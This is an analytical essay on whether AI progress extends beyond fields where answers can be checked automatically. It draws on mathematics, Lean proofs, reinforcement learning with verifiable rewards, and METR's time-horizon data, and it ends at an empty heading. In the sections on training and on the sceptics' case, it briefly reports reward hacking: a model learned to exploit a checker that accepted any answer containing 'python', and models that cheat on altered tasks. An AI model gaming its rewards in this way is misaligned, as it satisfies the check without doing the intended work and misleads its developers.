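# Is AI progress confined to fields where answers can be checked? The evidence from mathematics

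## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and their developers then train them further on particular kinds of task. Their gains have been most striking in mathematics and programming. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, points out that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, only three years after describing its models as good at grade-school mathematics. Anyone who projects that trend onto all other fields will expect a lot of progress in the next few years.

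Many observers hold that AI improves exponentially only in fields where a machine can easily check an answer, and that this growth will level off or stay confined to those fields. Todd (2026) reports hearing this argument against the near arrival of superintelligence more often than any other, but rejects it in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. MIT Technology Review took up the same dispute when it covered new measurements by the evaluation nonprofit METR. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), the coverage centred on how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

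### Three claims in one

The sceptical view combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The first is that growth so far has been exponential, meaning that some measure of ability has multiplied by the same factor over equal periods of time. The second, a *limit in height*, is that growth will flatten at a ceiling. The third, a *limit in scope*, is that fast growth happens only in some fields, however high it goes there.

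Actual positions combine these limits in different ways. Mukunda argues that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more, which suggests a limit in height that would apply to any field. By contrast, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a period of several years in which AI far surpasses humans in mathematics but still does worse than they do at most white-collar jobs. This is a limit in scope, with no apparent limit in height.

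The scope claim also needs a time frame. That essay predicts that hard-to-check fields will trail by perhaps two to five years or more, while Todd, who argues the other side, thinks they are a couple of years behind. These forecasts are close, and the claim that progress will *never* extend beyond the checkable fields is much stronger than either.

The phrase "bounded exponential" obscures these differences, since the bound can be a limit on how far progress can go or on which fields it can reach. Textbooks also use the term inconsistently. Lumen Learning's *Bounded Exponential Growth* applies it to both the S-shaped logistic curve and the curve of an object that warms or cools towards room temperature. SOWISO's *Limited exponential growth* uses its similar name only for the second family, whose simplest member is L(1 − e^(−kt)). Growth on that curve slows from the start, so it poorly describes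 anything that has been doubling.

### Exponential and logistic growth

An exponentially growing quantity follows the formula

y(t) = A₀ · e^(kt)

where A₀ is the starting value, t is time and k is the growth rate. As OpenStax's *Exponential and Logarithmic Models* derives, the doubling time is ln 2 / k. It does not depend on how large the quantity already is.

A logistic curve follows

f(t) = c / (1 + a · e^(−bt))

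where c is the ceiling, c/(1 + a) is the starting value and b sets the speed. Early on, the term a · e^(−bt) is much larger than 1, so the formula comes very close to (c/a) · e^(bt), which is an ordinary exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, at time ln(a)/b, and slows from there.

The table compares the curves for a growth constant of ln 2, so the exponential doubles every period. The two bounded curves have a ceiling of 100.

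| Periods elapsed | Exponential, from 1 | Logistic, from 1 | L(1 − e^(−kt)), from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 75 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 93.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 98.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 99.9 |

After four periods the logistic value is 13% below the exponential one, a difference that would be undetectable if measurement errors were that large. After eight periods the exponential value is more than three times the logistic one. If the ceiling were 1,000 instead of 100, the curves would diverge in the same way a little over three doublings later. Data that fit an exponential are therefore compatible with any ceiling well above the latest point, so the limit in height is very hard to confirm or refute until the curve has begun to bend. The rival fits to METR's data have this problem.

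The shape of a progress curve also depends heavily on what the vertical axis measures. Test scores and solve rates (the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted) cannot pass 100%, so they will flatten near the top even if ability keeps growing. METR's *time horizon* has no built-in maximum. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

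### What makes an answer checkable

Todd calls a task "verifiable" if people can check the answer quickly and accurately, which is a matter of degree. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passed or failed. The essay's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Its main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, and nearly all of those are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular in the first place, as the essay acknowledges.

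Five examples, with rough times, show how far apart tasks can be.

| Product | How people find out whether it is good | Time for one check | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof written in Lean | A program tests every step | Usually seconds or minutes | The theorem may not be the one intended |
| Program with unit tests | A computer runs it on prepared inputs | Seconds or minutes | The tests miss some errors |
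| Legal memo | An experienced lawyer reads it | Hours | Lawyers disagree, and no court may ever rule on the point |
| New drug | A trial compares patients with and without it | Years | Enormous cost, so few attempts |
| Research agenda | The field looks back on what came of it | A decade or more | No agreed standard, and nobody sees what the alternative would have yielded |

The table runs roughly from easy to hard, but tasks can be hard to check in different ways. A drug trial gives a fairly objective answer very slowly. A lawyer can assess a legal memo the same day, but another lawyer may disagree. For this reason, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single natural category, comparing it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter on that post expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest.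 If so, AI could take over the drug trial before the legal memo, since more trials can be run by spending more money, which wouldn't settle disagreements among lawyers.

Automatic checkers make mistakes even where answers are easy to check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of them. Rule-based programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of the right ones, often over notation, as when the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". Software tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Language models used as judges can be worse than either, and some have approved a response consisting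 of a single colon.

People can also make a task easier to check. With an answer key, someone can check an answer to a competition problem instantly instead of reading for an hour, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. Someone has to prepare the key or the tests beforehand, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a research agenda.

### How a check becomes training

Checkability matters so much because of one training method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Developers had previously trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a program that checks the answer. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised with its R1 model, the loop runs like this:

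1. The developers supply a problem together with a trusted answer or a set of tests.
2. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, say eight.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training program compares each reward with the group. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.
5. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely, and goes on to the next problem.

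If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. This strongly reinforces the rare successes. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. It also needs a checker that can keep up with a very large number of attempts, which a drug trial could not do.

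The loop strengthens whatever the checker accepts, right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a small model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Random mistakes like these largely cancel out. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this error, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. A judge of legal memos who slightly overrates confident prose makes this second kind of mistake, which is one reason to doubt that a decent judge can replace a real check.

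### What Lean guarantees

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, is one of the strictest checkers in use. It does not find proofs by itself, so a person or a model writes the theorem and each step of the argument as code. A small core program, called the kernel, then checks whether every step follows logically from the ones before it.

Lean's acceptance of a proof shows only that the proof follows from the stated axioms and proves the *formal statement*. That statement may not mean what the mathematician had in mind, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) stresses that only human review can catch such a mistake. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy example in which a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. Lean would correctly verify that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who takes the name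 at face value would believe this of all primes, but it is false for 2 and 3.

Mistakes of this sort are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 statements in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they produced a machine-checked proof that the statement was defective, for instance because its assumptions contradicted each other and so anything followed from them. Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so a careless translation of a textbook exercise can change its meaning without any error message.

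The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions that let a proof appear accepted when the kernel had not properly checked it. At least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from this bug. The Lean community has fixed it and released a stricter evaluator.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 shows this division of labour on a large scale. It consists of 175,187 machine-written files and came with no paper. A critic, Nielsen, noticed that a geometric condition inside the proof was the constant "True" and concluded that the proof was a tautology. Schiller (*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, 2026) rebuilt the archive, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, and confirmed that the condition was "True" but rejected Nielsen's conclusion. A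 proof can contain any number of empty steps and still be valid if the kernel accepts the whole proof.

The part a person has to check is tiny by comparison. Schiller checked that the theorem uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, and depends only on Mathlib's three usual axioms. The statement is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the trivial ones at −2, −4 and so on, has real part 1/2. A mathematician can compare that with a textbook in a minute. The comparison takes much longer for a statement built on newer, less familiar definitions.

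### Why mathematics became the test case

Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives the basic reason for testing the claim in mathematics, which is that a computer can verify the answers and the hardest problems reach the frontier of human knowledge. Other fields tend to offer only one of these. Chess and Go can be checked perfectly, but they are self-contained games. Essays and business plans can deal with almost any subject, but no program can verify whether they are right. An early 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk placed mathematics between these two kinds of field, and left open how far skill gained in mathematics would transfer to tasks outside a model's training.

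Open problems are also useful as tests because a solution nobody has found can't be in the training data, and the years mathematicians have spent on a problem give at least a rough idea of its difficulty. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a set of 68 significant unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems are written in Lean, and AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Because the list was fixed in advance, failures count along with successes.

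So mathematics is a good place to look for exponential growth and for a ceiling. It can't show on its own whether progress is confined to checkable fields, because both sides expect rapid progress in mathematics. Testing that also requires measuring how fast models improve at work that is hard to check. Todd's main complaint about the sceptics is that they confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. A model can write poor research agendas today and still be improving at them as fast as it is at algebra.

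That speed is hard to measure because any test needs a way to score answers, and more checkable tasks are easier to score. *benchmarking real work* makes this objection to time horizons. It calls a task "fuzzy" when the goal is unclear or when it is hard to tell whether anyone has met it, and argues that existing evaluations contain too few such tasks, even though they are common in long, real-world software projects.

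Coarse scoring misleads in the other direction. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave a single research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. When attempts were scored only as useful or useless, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Finer scoring showed steady improvement that had been visible years earlier. The first models' attempts were so far off that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, and the task itself would have looked uncheckable at the time.

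## The case that fast progress is confined to checkable fields

The argument for a limit in scope starts from how developers train models. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most recent gains in AI came from RLVR, or training against automatic checks.
2. RLVR works only where the check is cheap enough to run on an enormous number of attempts.
3. Most valuable work has no such check, and offers many plausible options at every step.
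4. Practice on checkable tasks improves other skills only partly.
5. Other fields will therefore improve more slowly, or level off lower.

This argument depends heavily on skills transferring only partly between fields. If skill gained in mathematics carried over completely to business strategy, AI could improve quickly at business strategy even if nobody could check its answers there.

### Where the recent gains came from

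Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, credits RLVR with most of the progress in AI capability during 2025. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says the method produced large gains in ability per dollar, so laboratories gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. Yann Dubois of OpenAI says in an edited interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, that the company optimised its early reasoning models, such as o1-preview and o3, mainly on problems with a known answer, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

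Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that progress depends on whether a model can practise. To practise, the model must be able to start each attempt from scratch, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. A corporate merger meets none of these conditions, since it happens once, takes months and comes with no score. When a model can't practise a skill, it has to acquire it through generalisation or weaker methods such as imitating people.

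Part of Dubois's account also counts against the sceptics. OpenAI has since applied the tools it built for checkable problems to reinforcement learning on real-world uses, and Dubois thinks this is why recent models feel so different. Looser rewards may therefore partly replace strict checks, to an extent that depends on whether models can exploit errors in the rewards.

An easy check doesn't guarantee fast progress either. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem with the essay's five properties within a few years. METR tested a similar claim in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) by looking for a change in the pace of public discoveries around January 2026. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 disclosed vulnerabilities by early August 2026, compared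 with 6 in all of 2025. Mathematics probably accelerated as well, though METR found this harder to measure.

However, seven records of optimisation showed no clear acceleration, even though each has a number to beat. Stockfish, a chess engine, has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, and METR could attribute none of that gain to AI. METR calls the result "somewhat of a puzzle" and suggests possible explanations, including differences in spending, in how well the problems suit language models, and in how much the laboratories keep secret.

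The sceptics' argument holds despite this finding, since it depends only on the claim that fast progress *requires* an easy check. But the finding makes slow progress harder to interpret. If AI improves slowly at legal work, the cause may be the lack of an easy check, or it may be whatever has held AI back on chess engines.

### Work that has no cheap check

Few scientists measure their progress by a single number. Physicists, chemists and biologists mostly rely on the qualitative judgement of their peers, as METR notes, and the exceptions tend to be problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking an idea is sometimes far harder than proposing it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose, though finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

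Benchmarks can hide how common hard-to-score work is. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on an OpenAI benchmark, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* attributes this to benchmarks' general bias towards clean, easily scored tasks. Slow adoption by businesses could also explain part of the gap.

In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer (2026) doubts that writing more checks would be affordable. The main obstacle is *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the check without doing what its developers wanted. Kruer thinks only a rigorous specification by experts in the field can prevent it, and very few people are expert both in a field and in writing specifications. Hardware companies already do this kind of work, and a typical processor project has, anecdotally, about three specification and validation engineers for every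 design engineer. Many specifications also change while people are building the product, so people must keep revising them.

By this reasoning, mathematics is the most favorable field AI will ever have. The statement of a famous theorem is already a rigorous specification, and mathematicians have examined it for decades. Navier–Stokes is therefore little evidence about fields where someone would first have to write the specification. Kruer's cost estimate, however, assumes that people do most of the writing. If models learned to draft good specifications, the cost would fall, although an expert would still have to confirm that each draft specifies the right thing.

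### A search with six steps

A missing check could matter so much partly because of the *breadth of search*, the number of plausible options at each step. Suppose a task takes six steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. Someone who guesses blindly and learns only at the end whether the whole path was correct faces 10⁶, or a million, possible paths. With a check after every step, the same person can find the right option before moving on, which takes at most 6 × 10 = 60 trials.

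A trained model does better than blind guessing, though. Suppose it picks the right option half the time at each of the six steps. It then completes the path with probability (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, so it needs about 64 full attempts on average, even if the only check comes at the end.

| | Check after every step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | At most 60 single-step trials | Up to 1,000,000 full attempts |
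| Right half the time | About 12 single-step trials | About 64 full attempts |

Learned judgement thus largely makes up for the lack of checks along the way, as it does in mathematics. Lean can check that a step is valid, but no program can certify that the step brings the prover closer to the theorem. Models that find long proofs must therefore already be good at judging which steps are promising.

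The example also shows that judgement can't replace checking, because someone still has to pick the one correct attempt out of 64. A checker that accepts all correct work and 5% of wrong work will accept the right attempt and, on average, about three wrong ones, so roughly three quarters of what it accepts is wrong. Longer tasks also require better judgement. Over 30 steps, a model that is right half the time at each step needs about a billion attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time needs about 24.

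A model also has to learn judgement, which in mathematics it can do by practising against final checks. In a field without a reliable final check, it has to copy experts or transfer the skill from another field. So the example weakens the claim that broad searches are hopeless without frequent checks, but it leaves open whether judgement learned in one field transfers to another.

An enormous search space with all-or-nothing answers turned out to be no great obstacle to a model with good enough judgement when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The result went against the forecast in Singh's *The Epistemological Asymmetry of Artificial Intelligence across Science and Mathematics*, which made a sensible argument that breadth of search explained why AI did well in the empirical sciences and remained limited in mathematics. An experiment can show that a hypothesis is nearly right,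 which helps direct the search, whereas a proof is either valid or not, and valid proofs make up a tiny fraction of all possible sequences of steps.

### Ord's lower plateau

In June 2026 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that AI progress on hard-to-check tasks follows a different curve from progress on checkable ones and levels off at a lower plateau. He was responding to a claim in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI systems have come towards designing and developing their own successors, known as *recursive self-improvement*.

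Anthropic describes three possible futures, including one in which progress stalls. It concedes that its many exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, and that more computing power and data may be unable to produce the judgement of a great researcher. But it considers this future unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, even "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Ord disputes that these capabilities all follow a single curve.

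Anthropic's evidence does show rapid improvement in skills that are harder to check. On the most open-ended programming tasks its staff gave to Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

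These figures are evidence against the claim that judgement doesn't improve at all, but much weaker evidence for a shared curve. Another copy of Claude judged two of the three measures, and for the third, code quality, Anthropic relies on the impressions of its staff, who do not all agree. All three measures also come from software and AI research, where models get more checkable practice than almost anywhere else, while Ord's view is mainly about other kinds of work.

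Ord had set out a possible mechanism in October 2025, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It concerns how much a model can learn from each unit of computing. In pretraining, a model predicts the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word, and immediately sees the right answer. Ord estimates that each token offers up to 16 bits of information early in training, and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it passed. If it passes with probability p, the result carries

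H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at most, when the model succeeds half the time. The model in the search example, which succeeds once in 64 attempts, would get only about 0.12 bits from each.

With 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that the longest tasks models could complete in 2025 took about a million tokens, which would make reinforcement learning roughly a million times less informative than pretraining for the same computation. This gap widens as tasks get longer. An agent that works on month-long projects and learns only whether each one succeeded would receive one bit a month.

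Reinforcement learning has nevertheless been very successful, and Ord's best guess is that it produces depth without breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than any human at particular Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Another DeepMind system was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Pretraining, by contrast, covers every topic people have written about, but it draws so heavily on human work that Ord expects progress to slow near the top of the human range, where there is nobody left to copy. He compares this to a poor country that grows quickly while it catches up with rich ones, and more slowly afterwards.

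Together, these two profiles would produce the lower plateau. AI would quickly surpass human experts in fields where answers are easy to check, but level off near the ability of the best people in fields where it depends on imitating them.

Ord cautions that the calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that real learning may fall well short of it in both kinds of training. Scores for partial success could provide more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also far more useful than others. It nearly always helps to learn whether a plan worked, but hardly ever to learn the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A model that has already learned a great deal in pretraining may need only a few well-chosen bits to make better use of that knowledge.

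New versions of GPT used to surprise even their makers with abilities that nobody had trained for. On this theory, Ord expects far fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning becomes the main way to train models, so a higher score on a benchmark will be weaker evidence of ability at other tasks. The theory would be undermined if these surprises kept coming regularly, or if AI passed the best humans in a hard-to-check field without slowing down.

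### Hilton's forecast of a lag

Jacob Hilton, an AI alignment researcher, draws a milder conclusion from similar premises. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, he defines a "vastly superhuman" system as one that could, within a couple of hours, return a formal proof or disproof of any statement that a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years. Hilton thought such a system was a serious possibility within four to eight years, but doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033.

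He is optimistic about mathematics mainly because training there is easy to supervise. Researchers needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI in areas such as board games and video games, where a program could supply the training signal automatically. Other bottlenecks, such as finding promising moves to explore and setting problems of suitable difficulty, proved easier to overcome.

In mathematics, developers still needed a way to generate new problems automatically, because nobody has an answer key for problems beyond human ability. The problems had to be varied enough to cover real mathematics and graded finely enough for a model to learn from. Developers also needed to translate ordinary mathematical language reliably into a formal one, so that a strict checker could judge the results. Hilton considered both within reach.

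Hilton thought AI had improved less impressively at managing a small business than at mathematics. He thought coding had kept pace with mathematics or fallen slightly behind, but his impression was that easy-to-check tasks had driven the gains, with some transfer to other tasks.

He expects hard-to-check fields to catch up eventually. They will keep improving through larger pretraining runs and through transfer. If an economically important task still improves too slowly, he expects companies will eventually find it worthwhile to collect *long-horizon feedback*, meaning real-world results that take a long time to arrive. He estimates a lag of two to five years or more because this data is expensive and the infrastructure to gather it could take several years to build, whereas the infrastructure for superhuman mathematics is essentially in place.

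Hilton's forecast deliberately excludes any speed-up from AI systems that do AI research themselves. One commenter objected that the forecast might depend heavily on this exclusion, because AI that is superhuman at easily checked tasks could write much of the code for AI research and so shorten the lag. The same commenter also suspected that the Olympiad results came from models that had become good at checking *informal* proofs, a skill that might extend to other fields. Hilton agreed that formal proof had probably not driven those results, but he still expected known answers to matter a good deal. He placed most of the economy's tasks in the fuzzier category that lags.

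About a year after the forecast, Hilton wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, which supports half of the forecast. The other half, that broad automation would lag behind superhuman mathematics, would be wrong if broad automation arrived at the same time without help from automated AI research.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, defends a stronger version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues against the idea that AI systems could improve themselves inside a data centre until they were superhuman at everything. He holds that getting good at most things takes practice, and that the data needed for practice does not exist for most work.

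There is plenty of writing about most kinds of work, but it differs from the work itself. Reed compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good. Programming is the big exception, since the text of a program is the work itself.

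Reed goes further than most skeptics, who would point only to missing data. More efficient learning might one day make up for scarce data, but he thinks neither efficiency nor simulation can replace data that doesn't exist. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of buyers will choose, and that information doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. He adds that an isolated AI would struggle even to tell whether it was improving. On SWE-bench, the programming benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept.

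If reinforcement learning generalised well, Reed would have expected AI companies to show it by now. Instead, he points to Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week building a training environment to fix a single failure observed in a model. His position would be undercut if someone convincingly showed that such training improves unrelated skills, or if an AI came out of a data centre and designed better military drones than people with experience at the front. Tests have begun to provide evidence on whether the training improves unrelated skills. Like Hilton, Reed does not rule out superintelligence, but he expects it to depend on companies using AI throughout the economy and learning from the results.

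In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the writer and interviewer Dwarkesh Patel offers a test based on what AI companies buy. He describes a supply chain of firms that build training environments, for instance to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, as people do, this preparation is pointless, so heavy spending on it suggests that the companies don't expect such learning soon. If a model learned an unfamiliar job from experience and the market for these environments then collapsed, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics.

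Kruer's position can be tested with more ordinary evidence. Kruer argues that models generalise well only to tasks very close to those in their training, and that small changes to a familiar task can make them fail or cheat. Kruer also notes that software firms still hire weak engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that the models need close supervision. The position would be refuted if models coped with such changes and firms stopped hiring people to supervise them. Hiring is an indirect measure, since firms may keep staff for legal reasons or out of habit. Testing models on altered tasks would be faster and more informative.

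In April 2025 Patel remarked that models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single new discovery. By August 2026 METR could list three problems from well-known collections that people had solved with AI that year. These solutions answer Patel's complaint, but all three were in mathematics, so they are not evidence of fast progress outside checkable fields.

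The mathematical results do not rebut the astrophysicist Adam Frank's version of this argument. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) calls the results an achievement without reservation, but points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. To meet this objection, an AI would have to choose for itself a question that physicists came to regard as important, and they could take years to decide whether it was. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects that the companies have not disclosed their methods.

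## The case that progress is general and other fields only lag

Most people who reject the sceptics' conclusion accept that AI is worse at strategy or fiction than at algebra. In December 2026 Benjamin Todd argued that AI is improving quickly in almost every field and is only a couple of years behind in those where answers are hard to check. Todd expects these fields to catch up because slower checks slow training but don't prevent it, and because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Researchers may also find more efficient learning algorithms, and Todd thinks the experiments needed are probably easy to check.

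Todd estimates that four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks, and that a better algorithm could make this happen much sooner. The evidence is benchmark scores and spending figures from fields such as law, philosophy and publishing. Todd concedes that conceptual reasoning, creative writing and *research taste*, the ability to pick good problems and experiments, may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

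### Level and rate

METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than humans did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results measure ability at one moment, so they don't rule out progress. Todd cites a similar test of philosophical judgement on which models have improved steadily for three years and would match experts in early 2028 if the trend continued.

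A field can be far behind and still grow just as fast. If ability doubles every d months and a second field trails the first by L months, the second stands lower by a factor of

2^(L/d)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 100 in two years (24/3.6, or about 6.7, doublings). If another field follows the same path two years behind, models that can complete 27-hour tasks in the leading field can complete only 16-minute tasks in the other. Someone who tried AI in both would probably conclude that it was useless in the second field, even though it would be able to complete 27-hour tasks there two years later.

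If AI's ability in one field is 100 times lower than in another, the weaker field is nearly four years behind when ability doubles every seven months, but only two years behind when it doubles every 3.6 months. So if growth speeds up equally in both fields, the delay shrinks even though the factor of 100 stays the same.

A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Two fields with equal doubling times produce parallel lines. If the trailing field doubles more slowly, the lines spread apart, and if it approaches a ceiling, its line flattens. The table shows how many times lower the trailing field would be in each case if it started 100 times lower and the leading field doubled every 3.6 months.

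| Months elapsed | Trailing field also doubles every 3.6 months | It doubles every 7.2 months | It starts at the same rate, with a ceiling 50 times its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 180 | 104 |
| 12 | 100 | 320 | 120 |
| 24 | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 36 | 100 | 3,200 | 2,100 |

Todd expects a nearly constant gap, while Ord's theory predicts a ceiling. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, a year of data is enough to detect the slower doubling, but detecting the ceiling takes about 20 months. By then the trailing field is already halfway to the ceiling.

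### Is the constant lag observed or assumed?

The best measurement of a lag comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or through web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. At a four-month doubling time, gaps of 40 and 100 times correspond to delays of 21 and 27 months. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

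This supports Todd's point that a low level need not mean slow growth. However, METR notes that benchmark tasks, including those for computer use, are nearly always easy to score. The study therefore measured a lag between two checkable fields, so it is weak evidence about whether hard-to-check fields follow the same pattern. The computer-use data were also limited. For OSWorld, the main benchmark, METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix without improvement in reasoning.

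Self-driving shows that the gap between fields can widen. Tesla's system doubled its performance only about every 20 months, which is a 2.3-fold improvement over two years. A field that doubles every four months would improve 64-fold in that time, so the gap between them would widen by a factor of 28. A lack of checkable results is unlikely to explain Tesla's slower progress, because a driver who has to take over knows at once that the system has failed.

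METR says it doesn't know whether AI performance on real work trails benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves at a different rate. Its first study found a little evidence for a constant factor, because performance followed similar trends on the messier and the cleaner software tasks. But few of the tasks were very messy.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is widening. He compares an extrapolation of METR's time horizons with horizons on real tasks inside Google and OpenAI, taking OpenAI's data from *Research acceleration* (2026). The extrapolation implies that in September 2026 the best models complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's internal estimate puts the real horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9, so the extrapolation is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. OpenAI's figure also grew much more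 slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did.

The difference in level is striking, but four months is too short to establish a difference in rate. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a horizon grows by a factor of about 2.2 in four months, so even if OpenAI had made no progress, the gap would only have slightly more than doubled. The extrapolation is also an estimate, based on a general index of AI capability. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do a fifth of them, no model could complete more than 80%.

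Epoch AI's findings are another sign that progress in different fields is diverging. It found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. If so, a lag that was constant before the acceleration is now growing.

Forecasts can depend heavily on the assumed rate of improvement in hard-to-check skills. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research as partly dependent on one such skill, judging whether a gain on some measure reflects real value. If this skill improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI surpasses the top human experts in June 2027. If it improves by only 0.5, the date moves to February 2029. Both rates are assumptions, and a constant lag between mathematics and hard-to-check work is also an assumption for now.

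### Why mathematics might help elsewhere

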